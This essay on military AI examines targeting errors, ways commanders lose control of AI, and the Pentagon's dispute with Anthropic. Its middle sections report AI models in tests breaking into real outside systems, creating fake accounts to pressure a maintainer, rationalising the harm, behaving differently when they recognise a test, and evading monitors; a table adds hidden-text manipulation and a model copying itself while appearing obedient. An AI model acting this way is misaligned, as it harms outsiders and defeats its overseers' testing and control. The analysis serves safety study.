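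A threat to survival explains Ukraine's haste fairly well. Russia faced no such threat in Syria, and the United States chose when to start its war with Iran. Hamas could not conquer Israel, though many Israelis saw the war as a fight for existence after the October attack. Armed forces can therefore be in a hurry because of a deadline their own leaders set. If rechecking each of the first 1,000 targets in Iran had taken an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could have finished in a working week.

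A low price matters too, but the owner's losses from a mistake probably matter more. A Tomahawk missile costs around $2 million, hundreds of times as much as many Ukrainian drones, yet the United States lost only a missile and some of its reputation in the strike on the school.

Fast feedback helps a rushed system improve, which makes rushing wiser. But it explains little of why the four forces rushed, because two of them went ahead largely without it.

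The last condition fits Gaza and Iran best. In both places, the army that saved time on checking did not bear the harm from any mistakes a check would have caught. Four cases are too few to prove that this was the cause, especially since both forces also had air superiority and more targets than their staff could examine.

Systems that commanders held back support the same explanation, because they show that commanders can resist considerable urgency when their own troops are at risk. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers every week, the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq but never let them patrol. Their guns had moved unexpectedly in earlier tests. Engineers said they had fixed the problem, but the robots would have worked next to American soldiers. Ukraine has also mostly kept drones that choose their own targets away from the front, where its infantry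 is close by. In Syria, Russia could use the Uran-9 without depending on it.

Allies and public opinion may sometimes have the same effect on behalf of outsiders, but they did not prevent the strike in Minab. In 2022, the Pentagon set up a programme to plan attacks with more information about where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, before the war. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. It might have identified the school, which had a website, though nobody can show that it would have.

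### The case for fielding early

Combat is the most realistic test of a weapon, because no peacetime range has an opponent who works as hard as the Russian army does to make a drone crash. The Skydio drone passed an American competition but failed in Ukraine. Drones that had been approved much faster succeeded there because their makers could see what Russian jammers did to them. Ukraine now invites foreign companies to have their weapons tested at the front for this reason.

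Waiting also leads to deaths. If a new drone would save ten Ukrainian soldiers a week, 260 more would die during a six-month trial, and the trial may still miss a serious fault. An army in that position is right to accept a drone that fails often, as long as the failures do little harm and somebody fixes them.

The same argument supports using Maven against some targets. A mobile missile launcher may fire on a city or a barracks within the hour, and finding it faster may save everyone there. But the naval base in Minab had been in the same place for years. The war has lasted nine months so far, and another week of checking fixed targets before it began would have added less than 3% to that time. Planners were short of time in the first days, but by July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

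### Mistakes that count as hits

The argument for learning in combat depends on armies finding out about their mistakes, and they notice a miss much sooner than a wrongly chosen target. In Ukraine, a unit that mistakes a tractor for a tank and destroys it may even earn points. The points system does reward restraint in one case, giving drone units many more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. Units get no similar reward for recognising a tractor and turning away.

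Abraham's sources said that the army in Gaza normally studied the results of a strike on a person but, to save time, skipped this step for junior suspects marked by Lavender. If so, the army lost its main way of checking, after the first sample, how often Lavender was wrong.

An official told AP (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school. Within a week, according to Cohen, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which check whether a strike hit and damaged its target. In the third stage, analysts review all the intelligence to understand what happened and how the strike affected the mission. They had not begun that stage by early July because nobody had ordered it.

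Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. They also said leaders remembered an assessment from the year before that had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The head of the intelligence agency that wrote it later lost his job. Another official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. On either account, the detailed lessons reached few people while the bombing continued.

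Friendly fire gets a quicker acknowledgement: Central Command confirmed the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait on the day it happened.

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the military and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven by the September after the Minab strike. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners also have to refresh old targets more carefully before a strike. An armed force can therefore correct an error that harms outsiders, at least after a disaster this widely reported. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, where the mistake about the school began.

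Requiring a person to approve each strike does not solve this. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London quoted by MyJoyOnline, argues that such speed and scale leave very little time to verify that a target isn't civilian. In the Minab case, even a reviewer with plenty of time could have approved the strike if all the information on the screen came from the same outdated record.

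Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask companies for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If 1% of the 13,000 strikes on Iran hit wrongly chosen targets, that would be 130 strikes. The strike on a school full of children was reported around the world, but a strike on an empty warehouse that had been misidentified would probably still be recorded as a hit.

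## Would military control prevent loss of control?

Maven did what its operators asked during the Iran campaign, and the strike on the school in Minab resulted at least partly from an old record that nobody had corrected. The planners made a terrible mistake, but they did not lose control of their software. A commander could lose control of an AI system in four ways, and armed forces are much better prepared for some than for others.

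| How the commander loses control | Example | What armed forces can do | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system malfunctions | A planning program misreads a map and sends a convoy down a mined road | Trials, incident reports, repairs | Faults that appear only in conditions nobody tested |
| An enemy manipulates it | Hidden text in a captured file makes the program rank a decoy as the top target | Teams that attack their own side's systems, secure networks | Attacks that nobody has tried before |
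| Its supplier restricts it | The company's model refuses to plan a certain kind of strike | Contract terms, a second supplier | The army may still need the company's engineers |
| It pursues aims of its own while appearing obedient | The program gives sound advice for months while copying itself to other networks | Limits on its access, network monitoring | Good behaviour in trials proves little |

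An army usually notices when its AI system malfunctions, when an enemy tricks the system or when a supplier blocks it, because something the army wanted doesn't happen. A system with aims of its own could keep doing useful work, so the army might see nothing to fix. NSPM-11's definition of controllability formally covers such a system, but operators can't correct a problem they haven't noticed.

### When a system recognises a test

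Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good results. A model that behaves well only when someone seems to be checking can earn the same rewards as one that always behaves well, so training may not distinguish between them.

Ordinary trials may not reveal that a model would break its rules in real operations. Suppose a planning model breaks its rules in one real operation in ten, but recognises 99% of trials as tests and follows the rules in all of those. Testers would see a violation in about one trial in 1,000, and the model would have a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without one, a record that would normally be good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. If more realistic trials cut the share that the model recognises to 90%, its chance of a clean record falls to about 5%. Making trials harder to recognise can therefore help more than running a few hundred extra ones.

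### The July incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

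Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. AISI said the actions caused no real-world harm. It also said that its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and that staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when they let it continue the task instead, it kept attacking in every run, even with all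 16 statements. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An army that checks a model by asking whether it would strike a hospital may therefore learn little about what the model will do halfway through a long and difficult task.

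Mythos 5 often justified its attack on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not a real person. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably came from a bias towards finishing the task.

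This isn't evidence that Mythos 5 had a secret long-term plan. A commander with a model like it would face a more ordinary problem, a system that oversteps its limits to carry out its orders. If ordered to disable an enemy radar, the model might break into a neutral country's power grid to do it.

### What a clean record proves

The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and four other models in 0.3% to 8%. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

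A model can score zero for several reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the limits of its task. But the newer Anthropic models also mentioned that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

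A model that recognizes a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave better if it had reason to believe real people were involved, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. In 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual use, OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation. A military model that made that mistake could treat a war as an exercise.

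Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that the scenario is not real. They studied only cybersecurity exercises, and their evidence about the cause of the misconduct is indirect because they did not know how the companies had trained the models. Still, an army should test models on long tasks with tempting shortcuts, find out why a model did not take a shortcut, and make trials hard to distinguish from real operations.

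Military testers may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Danger before fielding

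The July incident happened during a test, so a rule requiring testing before fielding would not have prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

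These cases were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Most military rules apply too late to catch problems like these. Even the early review under Directive 3000.09 covers the weapon, not the earlier training of a general AI model that the weapon might use. If a company trained a system capable of escaping its control, the danger could arise on the company's computers before the military had seen the system demonstrated. In his model of competing AI companies, Gan similarly separates the danger of having a powerful AI in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows.

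### Why military demand could help

No commander wants a system that ignores orders, and armed forces can afford research to prevent this. NSPM-11 has already made steerability a research priority. The AISI study shows that governments also fund such research outside their defence ministries.

Officials also understand what happens when command fails, because armies have always had to guard against spies, mutineers and officers who exceed their orders. Armies restrict access to secrets, record who opens which files, and require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, so they don't have to rely on people's word that they are loyal. The same methods can contain an AI system whose aims nobody knows. For example, a planning model could be allowed to read intelligence reports but be unable to send anything outside its network, and a separate team could have to approve any irreversible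 step. Ordinary security monitoring also caught the July incident.

These methods work less well against a system much more capable than the people watching it. "Superintelligence" means AI that is far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain that it might arrive suddenly because AI already helps engineers build better AI, and each improvement could speed up the next. They accept that this is uncertain, and that factories and procurement offices could slow the effects even if the research went fast. But if superintelligence did arrive suddenly, an army might have only months to adapt controls designed for much weaker systems.

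*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals could restrain one another. A state that raced to build superintelligence could come to dominate the others, or could lose control of it and harm everyone. Its rivals would have reason to prevent either outcome, starting with spying and cyberattacks on the project and, if those failed, bombing its data centres. Because of this threat, no state should expect a reckless bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

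The argument is attractive because it assumes only that governments act in their own interest. Even a government that did not care about foreigners would want to stop a rival from building a system that nobody could switch off.

The strategy of threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects also depends on rivals seeing the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A state might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The threat of sabotage could also encourage governments to hide their projects, and bombing a data centre could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

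Chinese officials seem to take loss of control seriously too. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

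The essay appeared in a journal written for the Party itself, so it is somewhat better evidence of official concern than a paper submitted to the United Nations. It is also consistent with the Party's insistence on controlling its armed forces. But it doesn't commit China to slowing down or testing anything, and a leader who read it could conclude that China must build superintelligence before a less careful rival does.

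### Why fear of a rival can outweigh caution

Some American officials have already drawn that sort of conclusion. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended developing AI that matches people at most mental work, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could be helping to start the race it fears losing.

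A government can be quite worried about losing control of AI and still decide to race. Suppose it thinks that losing to a rival would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe. If it goes carefully, it avoids a catastrophe but has a 60% chance of losing. If it races, that chance falls to 20%. On these invented numbers, racing looks better if the chance of it causing a catastrophe is below about 22%. If the government expects its rival to run the same risk anyway, it may see no reason to hold back.

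Military demand for control would change this calculation only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe or made states less afraid of delay. Improved off switches might reduce the risk. But a general who believes a system is 90% controllable might also be more willing to use it than one who believes it is 50% controllable. In some race models, safer technology likewise encourages states to deploy it.

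Secrecy adds to the problem. Armed forces have good reason to hide a model's weaknesses from an enemy, but this also hides them from researchers who could help. In the July case, a few people at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and AISI was also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic published its own analysis alongside AISI's. A classified military project could have cleared experts do a similar review, but fewer people would look, and the public might never learn what they found.

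### What an obedient system could do

An obedient AI system protects the person giving the orders more than anyone else. It could still bomb a clinic or help a government monitor all its critics if ordered to. Making it more controllable would help its owner do these things more reliably.

Military control of AI could also help someone seize power. Coups and crackdowns have usually needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon collapsed. Machines that obeyed whoever held the right codes would remove that obstacle.

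An AI model that can refuse unlawful orders offers some protection, but it might also refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. Someone has to decide which orders the model should refuse, and that could be the commander, the company that built it, or Congress.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 fighting over who decides how the military may use Claude. The department has used Claude for military purposes since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", phrases that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from a court opinion. According to the same opinion, Hegseth met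 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers later described a narrower rule in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Department of War.

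The department was declaring Claude a security risk while its planners were using the model in the bombing of Iran. That suggests the department's main objection was not to how well Claude worked.

The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Its supporters argue that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) stresses that operations become uncertain when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over its use. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two banned purposes, so the argument was more about who would decide how the military could use Claude in future than about a planned operation.

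Amodei said publicly in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If he was right, the ban would also have protected American troops. The department was demanding the freedom to use a product in a way its maker considered unsafe. Anthropic said in court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, and that every federal contractor had a stake in the principle (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

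The department had issued two designations under two different laws, so the cases went to separate courts, which reached opposite results:

- On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to pause the other. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to MeriTalk.
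- On 27 August the California judge set aside the first designation, having found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The order said of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
- On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of the danger.

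On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the department skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

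Both sides have a reasonable worry. An army can't plan around a model that might become unavailable during an operation, and voters never chose Anthropic to set military policy. But "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and Congress has not banned fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could also probably avoid one company's limit by finding another supplier, while a limit set by Congress would bind every supplier and every defence secretary.

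A contract that bans a use is also different from a technical ability to change or disable a model. The Pentagon wanted neither, but it could accept the ban and still remove the technical ability, for instance by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

If the Pentagon wins completely, it will have dealt with one of the four ways of losing control, restriction by a supplier. It will be no better at detecting a model with aims of its own, and it could be worse. Anthropic found its earlier incidents by searching its own transcripts, but it might not be allowed to read transcripts from a secret military network, so the Pentagon would need its own staff and tools to search them. Anthropic's monitoring is not a reliable safeguard either, because its searches and monitors have missed a lot.

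### What the White House accord commits anyone to

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei sat down with Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

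- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and oversees repairs

The first of these applies to training, so the accord includes the laboratory stage, which military rules mostly do not cover. The wording about breaking into other systems follows a series of incidents that several signatories had disclosed.

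The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulation and sets no penalties, although it says that laws might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but only if someone had passed them on to it.

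The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop more powerful models. In Gan's model, three racing companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 75%. If audits led all three to raise that share to 25%, the chance would fall to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%. If one company nearly stopped on its own, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the chance would still be 57%. The starting figure comes from an illustrative scenario, so the comparison between these outcomes matters more than the percentages.

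The commitments apply to the companies, not to the armed forces that buy from them. If an outside auditor found that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the accord would not require the company to publish the finding.
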